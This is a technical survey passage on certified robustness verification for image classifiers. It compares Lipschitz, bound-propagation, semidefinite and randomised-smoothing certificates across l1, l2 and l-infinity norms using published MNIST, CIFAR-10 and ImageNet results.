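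LipSDP estimates the Lipschitz constant more carefully, using a semidefinite program. To limit computation on larger networks, it can divide the network into smaller parts and multiply their constants, which makes the bound somewhat looser. Training for a small Lipschitz constant makes all these bounds more useful, but it can reduce accuracy on clean images. The MNIST network with a product of 1.14 classifies 87.5 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent for the one with a product of 1,132.

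Even the exact Lipschitz constant would not make these certificates complete. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) points out that the inputs a Lipschitz bound can just certify lie on a level curve of the network's output. In a ReLU network, this curve consists of straight pieces, but for l2 perturbations the points at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary can form a round arc. Straight pieces cannot match this arc exactly, so a Lipschitz certificate misses some robust inputs.

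### l1 balls and few-pixel attacks

For a single layer centred at 0, the proof that SDP-CROWN's offset is optimal works for any l_p ball if we replace ‖m‖₂ with the dual norm ‖m‖_q, although Chiu and colleagues state only the l2 case. For l-infinity, this gives CROWN's own offset, and for l1 it gives −ρ times the largest absolute entry of m. In the sum of 100 ReLUs, the l1 version raises the offset from −50 to −0.5 and the bound from −50.5 to the exact minimum of −1.

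An l1 ball is harder to use in deeper layers, because a change in one pixel affects many neurons. Suppose 100 neurons receive the same pixel through a random weight vector of Euclidean length 1. Changing the pixel by 1 moves the pre-activations by an l2 distance of 1 but an l1 distance of about 8. An l1 ball that contains all the reachable pre-activations must be at least about eight times as large as the input ball, and it may grow again at the next layer.

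The general version of Affine-Image Propagation covers l1 input balls, but it uses the same offset formula for every p from 1 to 2. It therefore treats an l1 ball as an l2 ball when computing the offset, and uses the true l1 ball only to minimise the final linear function. For the sum of 100 ReLUs, its lower bound is −5.5, which is much better than CROWN's −50.5 but still 5.5 times the exact minimum.

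Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen cite two earlier verifiers for l1 balls from 2021, one by Behl and colleagues and one by Wu and Zhang. They describe the first as a tight bound propagation for inputs in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. It can represent an l1-shaped polytope exactly but does not support intersecting that polytope with a box. Verifying image classifiers requires this intersection because pixel values have limits.

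The intersection is central to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's work on attackers who may change at most t pixels. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If a pixel ranges over [−1, 1] and its clean value is 0.7, lowering it to 0.3 is a change of 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, or about 0.24. They prove that the convex hull of the images the attacker can produce is the set of valid images in which these fractions add up to at most t. For colour images, each pixel contributes the largest fraction among its three colour values.

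The intersection of the box and the polytope gives tighter bounds than either set alone. One of the paper's examples has three pixels in [−1, 1], with clean values −0.3, 0 and 0.65. An attacker may change two of them. The first neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, which is 3.95 at the clean input. Changing only the first, second or third pixel can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

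| Set of allowed inputs | Calculation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 3.95 − 1.4 − 3 − 11.55 | −12.00 |
| Scaled l1 polytope | 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 | −19.15 |
| Convex hull | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 | −10.60 |

When the verifier uses the same three rules throughout this small network, it can prove that the output stays above 0 only with the convex hull. The polytope gives the loosest bound here because it includes attacks that use the whole budget on the third pixel and push it beyond its valid range.

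This method keeps the coupling between pixels but not between neurons, because each ReLU's lines still have to hold on the neuron's whole interval. If an attacker may change one pixel of an image at the centre of [−1, 1]ⁿ, the convex hull of the images they can produce is the unit l1 ball, so CROWN's bound on the sum of 100 ReLUs is as loose as it was for l1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's experiments are consistent with a loss of this kind. On its own, their method certified none of the 100 CIFAR-10 test images against one-pixel changes, although an exact verifier had shown 61 of them to be robust.

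The method is more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier for few-pixel attacks. CoVerD chooses sets of pixels such that every group of t pixels lies within at least one set, and then verifies each set separately. The original version allows all the pixels in a set to change at once. With the convex hull, only t of them may change, so CoVerD can certify larger sets and needs fewer of them. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

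## How large the gap is in measured networks

On trained image classifiers, α-CROWN often certifies almost none of the images that are robust to small l2 perturbations. The best evidence comes from the SDP-CROWN experiments (Chiu et al., 2025) and their follow-up (Chiu et al., 2026), which together cover fourteen networks. Both test only l2 perturbations, so they show how large the loss is under l2 but not how it compares with the loss under l-infinity or l1.

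### Nine networks under l2 perturbations

The 2025 experiments cover three MNIST and six CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and the largest has about 62,000 hidden neurons. Chiu and colleagues chose one l2 radius for each network and counted how many of the first 200 test images each verifier certified, so each image counts for half a percentage point. They also ran a PGD attack at the same radius to get an upper bound on the share of robust images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for four of the networks. MLP is fully connected and the others are convolutional. A dash means the verifier was too slow to run.

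| Verifier | MNIST MLP, radius 1.0 | MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5 | 0 | 24.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear program | 9 | 10 | 24.5 | – |
| β-CROWN (splitting) | 36 | 16 | 35.5 | 5 |
| GCP-CROWN (splitting and cuts) | 41 | 19.5 | 35.5 | 6 |
| Naive Lipschitz bound | 29 | 77.5 | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| LipSDP, whole network | 30.5 | 78.5 | 38.5 | – |
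| SDP-CROWN | 32.5 | 81.5 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53 | – | – | – |
| *Upper bound from PGD* | 54 | 84.5 | 47 | 72.5 |

The gap on ConvLarge is large even though the perturbations are small. An l2 radius of 8/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 8 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each. The network classifies 74 per cent of images correctly, and the PGD attack lowers this only to 72.5 per cent. Yet α-CROWN certifies only 5 of the 200 images, while SDP-CROWN certifies 127. Even the naive Lipschitz bound, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms, certifies 95.

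Splitting neurons into cases helps much more on the small network than on the large ones. On MLP, GCP-CROWN certifies more images than SDP-CROWN, but it takes 173 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for SDP-CROWN. On ConvLarge, β-CROWN's splitting adds only 2.5 percentage points to α-CROWN's result, and GCP-CROWN's cutting planes add one more. On the MNIST version of ConvLarge, β-CROWN certifies no images within its limit of 300 seconds per image.

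### Why the exact input ball is not enough

The linear program uses the true l2 ball at the input and solves the neuron-by-neuron relaxation exactly, but it certifies only 9 per cent of images on MLP, compared with 1.5 per cent for α-CROWN. On CNN-C it certifies the same share as α-CROWN but takes about 0.3 hours per image instead of 5.8 seconds. A verifier that uses the exact input ball can therefore still miss most certificates, because the triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately.

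The full semidefinite relaxation uses the same input ball and intervals but relaxes the ReLUs jointly. On MLP, it certifies 53 per cent of images instead of 9. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the loss comes from ignoring the coupling between neurons.

The 53 per cent figure conflicts with the later paper by Chiu and colleagues (2026), who reused this network and radius. They got identical results for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the naive Lipschitz bound, but only 50.5 per cent of images survived their PGD attack. If the 200 images were the same, the semidefinite verifier certified at least five that the later attack broke, which would be impossible if both results were correct. The 2026 paper leaves out the semidefinite verifier and does not discuss the discrepancy. The linear program's weakness does not depend on the disputed figure, because the best verifier in the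 2026 paper certifies 49.5 per cent of images on MLP.

### How many robust images α-CROWN misses

The 2026 results also narrow the range for the true robust accuracy. On all nine networks, the share of images that Affine-Image Propagation with splitting certifies is within two percentage points of the attack's upper bound. On MNIST ConvSmall both figures are 84.5 per cent, so that is the exact robust accuracy, whereas α-CROWN certifies no images.

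Subtracting α-CROWN's result from the best certified accuracy gives a lower limit on its shortfall that does not rely on an attack. The shortfall ranges from at least 21 percentage points on CNN-C to at least 84.5 on MNIST ConvSmall, with a median of at least 48 across the nine networks. With only 200 images, differences of two or three points between verifiers might not hold for the whole test set, but shortfalls this large are far beyond sampling error.

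Five of the CIFAR-10 networks are tested at radius 24/255, and α-CROWN does worse on those with more filters in the first layer. It certifies about half of the robust images on the two networks with 8 filters (CNN-C and ConvDeep), about an eighth on the two with 16 (CNN-A and ConvSmall), and none on the one with 32 (CNN-B). The networks also differ in depth, filter size and accuracy. The earlier estimate for random filters predicts this trend, because R_p grows with the square root of the number of filters that read each patch. But that factor is the same for every norm, so the trend is not evidence of a preference for l-infinity.

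### Networks without Lipschitz training

Chiu and colleagues trained all nine networks in a way that suits l2 verifiers. They first trained each model normally, then trained a copy from scratch to reproduce the first model's outputs while keeping the copy's spectral norms small. They describe the aim as making the networks "1-lipschitz". The products of the spectral norms ranged from 0.79 to 5.13, with ConvLarge the highest.

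A small product of the layers' spectral norms tightens both the naive Lipschitz bound and the ball that SDP-CROWN uses at each layer. Training that penalizes these norms might even loosen α-CROWN's bounds, because it may make each layer stretch all directions by similar amounts, and a layer that preserves lengths can have an R₂ as high as √n. The experiments do not test this.

The 2026 paper adds five networks from earlier work by Salman and colleagues and by Dathathri and colleagues. These networks were trained without the penalty, and their spectral-norm products range from 325 to 1,132. In the table of certified accuracies below, NOR marks normal training and ADV or Adv marks adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

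| Network and l2 radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-Image Propagation | The same with splitting | Upper bound from PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3 | 30.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0 | 3.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5 | 25 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
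| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

α-CROWN certifies at most 5 per cent of images on any of these networks, so Lipschitz training cannot be the only reason for its poor l2 results. Its shortfall against the best certificate is between 41.5 and 96.5 percentage points. The naive Lipschitz bound, which was far ahead of α-CROWN on most of the first nine networks, certifies nothing on any of these five.

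SDP-CROWN's success depends much more on how the network was trained. CNN-A-Adv has the same architecture as the Lipschitz-trained CNN-A. SDP-CROWN certifies 49 per cent of images on CNN-A, where 55.5 per cent survive the attack, but only 9 per cent on CNN-A-Adv, where 63.5 per cent survive. The drop is not due to a shortage of robust images, because more images survive the attack on CNN-A-Adv even though its radius is larger (32/255 instead of 24/255). BICCOS, which combines splitting with cuts, certifies more images than SDP-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv.

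For the three CIFAR-10 networks, 11 to 14.5 per cent of images survive the attack, but no verifier certifies them. Some of these may be robust, and a stronger attack or a longer search might break others. Chiu and colleagues limited each splitting run to 150 seconds.

### Where the l2 loss arises

In 2025, Chiu and colleagues also measured the offsets on three networks, averaging them across all layers and 90 cases for each network. On CIFAR-10 ConvSmall and ConvLarge, α-CROWN's average offset fell sharply as the radius grew, while SDP-CROWN's did not. The loss on trained networks therefore appears in the offset, as it does in the sum of 100 ReLUs.

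Another test in the 2026 paper adds the parts of Affine-Image Propagation one at a time. On Lipschitz-trained networks, all versions give almost the same average bounds, because the ball from the spectral norms already fits closely. On the other networks, the bounds improve at each step, as the verifier first sets its own slopes, then adds the affine-image constraint, then tunes the weights in the row sums. The second step changes only how the verifier describes the set of pre-activations, so its gain shows that part of SDP-CROWN's remaining looseness comes from ignoring how the first layer makes neurons move together.

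### The same linear program under l-infinity

The 2025 experiments use the same linear program that Salman and colleagues had used for l-infinity, so the norms can be roughly compared. Salman and colleagues' figures imply that it certified between 46 and 59 per cent of the robust images at l-infinity radius 0.1 on their MNIST network, which had two hidden layers and was trained on PGD attacks. On MLP, which also has two hidden layers, it certifies about 18 per cent of the images that are robust at l2 radius 1.

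A preference for l-infinity would produce a difference in this direction. The difference is larger than the calculation for random dense layers suggests, since CROWN was almost equally loose for l-infinity and l2 in that calculation. But the two networks were trained differently, and the radii may not be equally difficult. A larger radius usually leaves more neurons unstable, so the choice of radii alone could produce much of the difference.

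### Certified radii in three norms

Comparing norms on the same network controls for architecture and training. Xiao, Ma and colleagues note in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* that many verifiers accept only l-infinity perturbations, so they cannot be used for this comparison. CNN-Cert, a bound-propagation framework for convolutional networks, accepts l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations.

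*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives certified radii in all three norms for nine small MNIST networks with 3 × 3 filters. It compares two earlier verifiers, DeepCert and VeriNet, which both relax neurons one at a time. The networks use sigmoid, tanh or arctan activations, which are curved and so, unlike a stable ReLU, are never exactly linear over an interval.

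The table shows DeepCert's radii for four of these networks and the original CROWN paper's average radii for its four-layer dense ReLU network. The last two columns are ratios of these radii.

| MNIST network | l-infinity radius | l2 radius | l1 radius | l2 ÷ l-infinity | l1 ÷ l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ReLU, 4 layers (CROWN) | 0.00997 | 0.228 | 1.88 | 22.9 | 8.2 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid, 4 layers | 0.03587 | 0.24017 | 0.55843 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
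| Convolutional, tanh, 4 layers | 0.01015 | 0.08234 | 0.20855 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Convolutional, sigmoid, 6 layers | 0.03602 | 0.17939 | 0.35227 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional, tanh, 6 layers | 0.00896 | 0.06245 | 0.16180 | 7.0 | 2.6 |

The ratios of the certified l2 and l1 radii to the l-infinity radius are much smaller in the convolutional networks than in the dense one. This fits the earlier calculation, in which separate patches loosen l2 and l1 bounds but not l-infinity bounds. The l2 ratio also falls as the convolutional networks get deeper, for all three activations.

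The true radii may follow the same patterns, so neither pattern proves that the bounds are looser for l2 or l1. Consider a linear classifier with one weight of 1, 48 weights of 0.3, and zeros elsewhere. An exact verifier would find an l2 radius 6.7 times the l-infinity radius and an l1 radius 2.3 times the l2 radius, the same ratios as for the sigmoid network with four layers. A network whose decision depends mainly on a few pixels could therefore produce such figures even if the bounds were exact.

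The comparison between DeepCert and VeriNet doesn't resolve this either. With four or five layers, their radii differ by less than 1 per cent in every norm. With six layers, VeriNet's radii are 7 to 16 per cent smaller. The reduction is largest for l-infinity in the sigmoid and arctan networks, but for l1 in the tanh networks. Both verifiers ignore the coupling between neurons, so the same loss of tightness may affect both sets of results.

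MaxLin, the verifier that Xiao, Ma and colleagues introduced for networks with max pooling, also uses the same procedure for all three norms. It searches for the largest certifiable radius in 15 steps, starting with an upper limit of 1. As printed, the algorithm never raises this limit, so it cannot return an l1 radius above 1. On a network like the dense one in the table, the search would understate l1 robustness but not robustness in the other two norms.

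### An experiment that could separate the norms

For the two-neuron network g, α-CROWN's certified radius divided by the attack radius was highest for l-infinity and lowest for l1. An experiment could test whether trained networks usually show the same order by computing this ratio in each norm for the same network and image.

Several details could distort the answer:

- The attack has to be about equally strong in every norm. On small networks, a complete verifier could replace it and supply the true radius.
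- The verifier should compute every hidden interval with a backward pass from the true input ball, not with IBP.
- The attack and the verifier should treat pixel limits in the same way.
- The search needs a separate upper limit for each norm, high enough that it never cuts off a radius.

Comparing dense and convolutional networks of similar accuracy would test the prediction that l2 bounds loosen more when neurons take input from separate patches. Each architecture would also need several versions, one trained normally and others trained against each norm, because training for l-infinity certificates can itself tighten l-infinity bounds. The five networks without Lipschitz training would be a convenient starting point because their l2 results already exist.

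Repeating the measurements with a verifier that keeps the coupling would help identify the cause. If l2 bounds are loose because the verifier ignores the coupling, keeping it should increase the l2 radii much more than the l-infinity radii, at least in convolutional networks. The general version of Affine-Image Propagation could serve as this verifier, although its l1 bounds can still be loose.

In the 2026 experiments, α-CROWN took 2.2 seconds per image on CNN-A, a small network. At that speed, the α-CROWN part, a 15-step search in three norms on 100 images, would take just under three hours.

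## Comparing certified defences across threat models

A leaderboard that Li and colleagues compiled from papers published up to August 2022 lists one CIFAR-10 defence that certifies 60.5 per cent of test images at l-infinity radius 2/255 and another that certifies 59.2 per cent at l2 radius 36/255. These percentages would show that the first defence is slightly more robust only if the two radii were comparable, the two verifiers were equally tight, and training had not adapted either model to its own verifier. In practice, all three assumptions usually fail.

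### Comparable radii

Neither of these balls contains the other. The l-infinity attacker can change every pixel value by two brightness steps, which adds up to an l2 distance of about 111/255, three times the l2 attacker's budget. But the l2 attacker can change a single value by 36 steps. Each defence therefore covers attacks that the other does not, and the scores depend on the radius each group of researchers adopted. At 8/255, the other usual l-infinity radius, the leaderboard's best defence based on linear relaxation certifies 35.0 per cent, and the order of the scores reverses.

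One could instead choose the two radii so that attacks succeed on the same share of images for a reference model. The match would hold only for that model, because the ratio between the true radii varies between models.

Rankings depend on the radius even within one norm. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, compare networks whose layers cannot lengthen a perturbation, so that a Lipschitz bound gives the l2 certificate directly. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for one of their own networks and for AOL, an earlier design with almost orthogonal layers:

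| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at l2 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LipNeXt does better at the two smaller radii and AOL does better at the largest. The ranking depends on the radius even though both defences use the same norm and the same kind of certificate, so no radius is neutral for comparing defences across norms.

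### Equally tight verifiers

The gap between certified accuracy and true robust accuracy depends on the verifier, the norm and the network. On the ConvLarge network, changing only the verifier raised certified accuracy under the l2 norm from 2.5 to 63.5 per cent. Li and colleagues found in their benchmark that linear relaxation usually did best on larger networks, because complete verifiers were too slow and the other methods certified almost nothing. Its certified accuracy was still far below the upper bound from PGD attacks.

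The two defences at the start of this section use different verifiers: linear relaxation for l-infinity and Lipschitz-bounded layers for l2. The difference of 1.3 percentage points between the defences is very small compared with how much either verifier might underestimate robust accuracy.

### Training that suits the verifier

In certified training, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other classes' scores for each training image. Training then minimises the usual classification loss on these worst-case scores. Gradient descent can lower that loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that this verifier's bounds become tighter.

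The l-infinity experiment on MNIST, in which IBP training beat CROWN training, indicates roughly how strong the second effect is. Jovanović and colleagues measured each relaxation's tightness on one normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and then trained the same architecture with each relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness on a normally trained network | Certified after training with it, radius 0.3 (%) |
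|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. This would not happen with a perfect optimiser, because the same paper proves that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best network for the tighter one certifies at least as many images. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but scores 3.1 points lower, so the loss must come from the optimisation. A verifier's weakness on ordinary networks therefore doesn't reliably predict its scores on networks trained for it.

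For l2, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) compares certified training with training on PGD attacks, using α,β-CROWN to verify both. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the certified share was 56.6 per cent after certified training and 10.2 per cent after PGD training. At radius 0.25, the shares were 71.2 and 23.3 per cent. Some of this difference may reflect real robustness rather than tighter bounds, but the comparison includes no attack results that would separate the two.

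The architecture can also be adapted to a verifier. LipNeXt multiplies its features by orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. No step can increase an l2 distance, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is a very loose bound for most networks, is at most 1. A neuron-by-neuron verifier would probably do badly on LipNeXt, because CROWN's l2 bound was too large by the full factor of √n for the sum of absolute values considered earlier.

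Li and colleagues describe similar mismatches between other methods. A model trained to classify noisy images suits randomised smoothing, but it may have too many unstable neurons for linear relaxation to certify it. Models trained for linear relaxation tend to get poor smoothing certificates because they are not specifically trained on noisy images.

### Randomised smoothing and the l2 norm

Unlike bound propagation, randomised smoothing favours the l2 norm. The smoothed classifier runs any base classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the class predicted most often.

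Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the base classifier returns the top class with probability p > ½. Then no perturbation with l2 norm below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see why, fix a perturbation δ and ask which base classifier would suffer most from it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it is one that returns the top class on a half-space whose edge is perpendicular to δ. Moving the input by δ lowers that classifier's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖₂ < r. Only the length of δ matters, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction.

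An l-infinity box fits inside this l2 ball only if its corners do, so the certified l-infinity radius is r/√n. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is 1.16. For a CIFAR-10 image, that gives an l-infinity radius of about 5.4/255. For a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet, n is 150,528 and the radius is only 0.76/255, although the l2 certificate is the same.

No conversion that uses only p can certify an l-infinity radius larger than r/√n, because the classifier could be a half-space whose edge is perpendicular to the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1), and the l-infinity radius of that half-space is exactly r/√n. The actual classifier may be much more robust. For example, if its decision depends on a single pixel value, its l-infinity radius is as large as its l2 radius. For l1, the worst half-space has its edge perpendicular to one axis, so the certified l1 radius is r, the same as for l2.

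More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but the base classifier then has to recognise noisier images. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.99993, which gives r ≈ 3.8σ. Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet needs an l2 radius of r ≈ 12.2, so σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. On CIFAR-10 it needs r ≈ 1.74 and a σ of at least 0.46.

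Other noise distributions help with l1, and uniform noise gave the best l1 results in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. They also report that smoothing for l-infinity gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, which agrees with theoretical results on the limits of smoothing.

### Which methods led in 2022

The bias of each method is visible in the 2022 leaderboard. The table gives the highest certified accuracy for some of its settings.

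| Dataset | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.1 | 97.95 | Interval bounds | Deterministic |
| MNIST | l-infinity, 0.3 | 93.20 | Lipschitz-bounded layers | Deterministic |
| MNIST | l2, 0.5 | 98.2 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 68.2 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 40.06 | Lipschitz-bounded layers | Deterministic |
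| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.25 | 81 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |
| CIFAR-10 | l1, 1.0 | 63.07 | Smoothing with a Lipschitz argument | Deterministic |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | 38.2 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | 45 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |
| ImageNet | l1, 1.0 | 55 | Smoothing | Probabilistic |

Neuron-by-neuron relaxations, including IBP, hold 13 of the 20 top-five places for l-infinity on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They hold one place for l2, with 52.0 per cent at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and none for l1. One would expect this pattern if their bounds were tighter for l-infinity, but also if researchers had mostly tuned these methods for that norm. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from a leaderboard alone.

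Smoothing leads for l-infinity only at small radii. To certify an l-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothing must certify an l2 radius of 0.43, and smoothing methods take the first two places. At 8/255, the required l2 radius is 1.74, and no smoothing method is in the top five. The ImageNet entries also fit the √n conversion, which equates an l-infinity radius of 1/255 with an l2 radius of about 1.52. The certified accuracy of 38.2 per cent at that l-infinity radius lies between the same work's 45 per cent at l2 radius 1 and 28 per cent at l2 radius 2.

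Comparing the leaderboard's columns can also mislead, because a column may omit a defence stronger than its best entry. For l2 on CIFAR-10, the best entry at radius 36/255 (0.14) is 65.6 per cent, but the best entry at 0.25 is 81 per cent. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the second defence certifies at least 81 per cent at 36/255 as well. It is presumably missing from that column because its paper did not report that radius.

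### More recent results

Deterministic l2 certificates have improved a great deal since 2022. The table gives recent deterministic results on CIFAR-10 from Hu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues. The LipNeXt network in the table has 512 million parameters and was trained partly on synthetic images from a diffusion model. SABR is an l-infinity training method that finds an adversarial example and then applies IBP to a small box around it.

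| Norm and radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Training or model | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 61.2 | 76.0 | Trained for l-infinity and l2 | α,β-CROWN |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 36.3 | 51.8 | SABR | α,β-CROWN |
| l2, 36/255 | 81.7 | 92.7 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound |
| l2, 108/255 | 55.8 | 92.7 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz bound |
| l2, 0.5 | 56.5 | 78.6 | Trained for l2 | α,β-CROWN |
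| l1, 1.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 | Same l2-trained network | α,β-CROWN |

Neither l-infinity figure beats the 2022 leader at its radius. For l2 at 36/255, the best deterministic result rose from 59.2 to 81.7 per cent. On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent at l2 radius 36/255 and 22.4 per cent at radius 1, whereas Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that only smoothing could certify anything there. The radius-1 figure is about half of what smoothing had reached by 2022, although smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic. The two LipNeXt figures come from separate networks, each trained with perturbations up to 1.5 times its test radius.

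Hu and colleagues' claim to state-of-the-art results is doubtful at their largest radius, 108/255. The l2-trained network of Jiang and colleagues certifies 56.5 per cent at the larger l2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that much at 108/255, where LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent. The two are effectively tied, because the 56.5 per cent figure comes from only 1,000 test images.

The 56.5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the l2 experiments by Chiu and colleagues, in which even CROWN with splitting and cuts (BICCOS) certified only 13.5 per cent of images on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a quarter of this radius. Certified training may explain the difference, since Jiang and colleagues' own PGD-trained network got only 10.2 per cent. An independent check with a second verifier and an attack would help to settle the question. The l1 result should be checked in the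 same way, since it comes from the same network.

LipNeXt's recent gains come largely from the model rather than the verifier. At 256 million parameters, the synthetic images raised its score at 36/255 from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent, and doubling the model's size added another 2.5 points, while the kind of certificate stayed the same. For l-infinity at 8/255, Li and colleagues compare the best certified defence, which certifies 40 per cent, with the best uncertified one, which has more than 65 per cent accuracy under strong attacks. Those are different models, so the gap reflects both loose bounds and any accuracy a model gives up to be certifiable.

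The specialised methods have only a modest advantage at small l-infinity radii. LipNeXt's l2 certificate at 108/255 implies an l-infinity certificate at 1.95/255 for the same 55.8 per cent of images. This is within about five percentage points of the network trained for l-infinity and l2 at 2/255. The l2-trained network of Jiang and colleagues certifies nothing at 8/255, but its l2 certificates imply that 56.5 per cent of images are safe at 2.3/255. Much of the apparent contrast between the norms therefore depends on which radius the table uses.

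### MMR-Universal

Some defences aim to certify one model in several norms at once. Croce and Hein's MMR-Universal (2019) was the first to do this for every l_p norm with p ≥ 1. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear within a region around each input. When the region's boundaries and the decision boundaries are all far from the input, the exact certificate for any norm follows from a linear function.

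Within a region, every hidden pre-activation is a linear function of the input, and the neuron switches where that function is zero. The l_p distances from the input to these switching surfaces and to the decision boundaries follow from the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers. MMR-Universal uses the distances to all the decision boundaries and to a chosen number of the nearest switching surfaces. It adds a penalty of 1 − d/γ for each distance d below a target γ, with separate targets for l1 and l-infinity.

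Within a linear region, the l1 and l-infinity guarantees together imply an l2 radius of about √(ε₁ε_∞), by the half-space argument given earlier, so training does not need a separate l2 term. For l1 radius 2 and l-infinity radius 2/255, the implied l2 radius is about 0.125.

Croce and Hein measured the share of images whose classification withstands perturbations in all three norms, using 1,000 test images per dataset. The percentages below are converted from their error rates.

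| Dataset | l1, l2 and l-infinity radii | Clean accuracy | Certified in all three | Upper bound from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0 | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4 | 47.1 | 56.5 |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 36.2 |

The ten other training methods tested were certified in all three norms for at most 19.1 per cent of images on any dataset, and most were at or near zero. A network with no certified images can still withstand attacks. An MNIST network trained on l-infinity attacks kept 95.3 per cent accuracy under all the attacks, compared with 87.6 per cent for MMR-Universal, although the verifiers certified none of its images.

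The certificates came from two verifiers, a mixed-integer solver and the linear relaxation of Wong and Kolter, which relaxes each ReLU separately with the same lines as Fast-Lin. Croce and Hein list the mixed-integer method among their attacks only for l-infinity, which suggests that the l1 and l2 certificates come from the relaxation, whose neuron-by-neuron bounds tend to be loose for those norms. Unlike other training methods, MMR-Universal avoids most of this looseness by keeping neurons stable over the balls, and on two of the four datasets its certified accuracy is within a percentage point of the attack bound.

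### CURE

CURE, the training method that Jiang and colleagues propose, trains for l2 and l-infinity and then tests on l1 as well. For each norm, it searches for an adversarial example and applies IBP to a small box around it, as SABR does. The simplest versions add the two losses, take the larger one, or assign half of each batch to each norm. The full version, CURE-Scratch, makes two additions to the larger-loss version:

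- For images that IBP already certifies in one norm, it penalises differences between the pattern of bounds across classes for that norm and the pattern for the other.
- After each epoch, it compares the weight changes from certified training with those from ordinary training, and mixes in the ordinary changes in the layers where the two point in similar directions.

CURE-Finetune starts from an l-infinity network that is already trained, uses only the first addition, and trains for a fifth as many epochs. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent at l-infinity radius 8/255, l2 radius 0.5 and l1 radius 1.

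| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only (SABR) | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, larger loss | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

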